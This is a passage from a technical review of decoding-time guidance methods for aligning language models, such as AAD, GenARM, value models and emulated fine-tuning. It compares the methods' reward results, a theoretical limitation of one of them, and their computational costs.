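One experiment supports the idea that the useful information is in the log-ratio. When the researchers replaced the reference model with smaller, separately tuned Llama models, the average reward of an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset fell from 5.9 to below 2.8, about the level of greedy DPO. Subtracting an arbitrary weaker model's predictions is therefore not enough to achieve the higher reward.

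Other results fit the theory less well. When all of a model's parameters were fine-tuned, rather than a small added set, the EFT variant scored higher than AAD in three of twelve cases. With models trained by PPO, AAD raised the reward on two datasets, but on a third it scored 3.0 where greedy decoding scored 7.2. Berdoz and colleagues explain that AAD relies on a gap between the models that PPO does not preserve. But a PPO model at the regularised optimum would have the same log-ratios as an ideal DPO model, so the failure shows that trained models can be far from that optimum.

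When AAD was extended with beam search, rewards fell rapidly as the number of beams grew, which is the clearest sign of errors in the estimate. If the log-ratios were exact, their total would rank complete responses by reward, so a more thorough search for a high total should find better responses. Rewards improved only when the researchers left out the log-ratio at prefixes where the next token was easy to predict. AAD works partly because it scores only the next token, among a few plausible candidates.

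### Reward models and value functions trained for guidance

A separately trained model can also supply the guidance. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a language model $\pi_r$ as a reward model for next tokens, with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)-\beta_r\log\pi_r(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This is the DPO loss without the reference model. To generate text, GenARM multiplies a base model's next-token probabilities by $\pi_r(a\mid s)^{1/\beta}$. Because training involves no base model, one reward model can guide several base models, and developers can combine reward models for different aims. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the approach to balance several aims with a single reward model.

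Xu and colleagues prove that $\log\pi_r(y\mid x)$ can represent any reward for complete responses, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The proof does not cover GenARM's token-by-token sampling rule. Suppose opening a has one possible continuation and opening b has 1,000, and all 1,001 responses have the same reward. A perfectly fitted $\pi_r$ gives every response equal probability, so it opens with b 1,000 times as often as with a. If the base model chooses a and b equally often, GenARM at $\beta=1$ opens with a only 0.1% of the time, although the equal rewards give no reason to change the base model's probabilities. DPO's log-ratios would all be zero here, because the reference model accounts for the number of continuations.

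On 300 dialogue prompts with 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's response in 48% of cases and DPO's in 45%. GenARM also won about two thirds of its comparisons with ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Some of GenARM's advantage may come from sharper probabilities. GenARM's reward model started as a copy of the base model, so at $\beta=1$ the formula squares the base model's probabilities even before training. Guiding the base model with an untrained copy of itself would measure this effect.

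A 7-billion-parameter reward model also guided generation by a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. On AlpacaEval 2, this guidance achieved more than 70% of the gain expected from training the large model with DPO when the opponent was the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, and about half of the gain in unadjusted win rate when the opponent was GPT-4.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) compared DPO-style log-ratios with value models trained by regression to predict rewards. The value models often gave better trade-offs between competing aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper attributes this to the preference-trained model, which converged poorly and passed its flaws directly into its log-ratios. This is good evidence that regression was more dependable for training, but it does not show that a well-trained DPO model would give worse guidance.

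Value models have the disadvantage of requiring more computation. A language model computes the probabilities of all next tokens at once, while a standard value model scores one prefix at a time. *MAVIS* (2025) points out that scoring every possible next token requires one sequence for each token in the vocabulary, so practical methods score only a few candidates. The table shows the computation for each token of the response.

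| Method | Models run for each token |
|---|---|
| Beam search with five beams | DPO model on five prefixes |
| Emulated fine-tuning | Large model once, two small models once each |
| AAD | DPO model and reference model once each |
| GenARM | Base model and reward model once each |
| Standard value model | Base model once, value model once per candidate |

AAD generated text at about half the speed of greedy decoding when run on one processor, and at about three quarters of that speed when run on two. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens. Transfer Q Star, which generates a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidate tokens, took 131 seconds.

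Emulated fine-tuning can run faster if the small tuned model proposes several tokens for the large model to check together. With Llama 2, this raised the speed from about 6 to as many as 15 tokens per second without changing the distribution of responses. The large model alone generated about 9 tokens per second.

Training on guided responses can also avoid the extra computation at generation time. Berdoz and colleagues used AAD's outputs as preferred responses for another round of DPO. On UltraFeedback, the new model's greedy responses beat the original's 62% of the time. A second round removed the gain, with a win rate of 49.9%.
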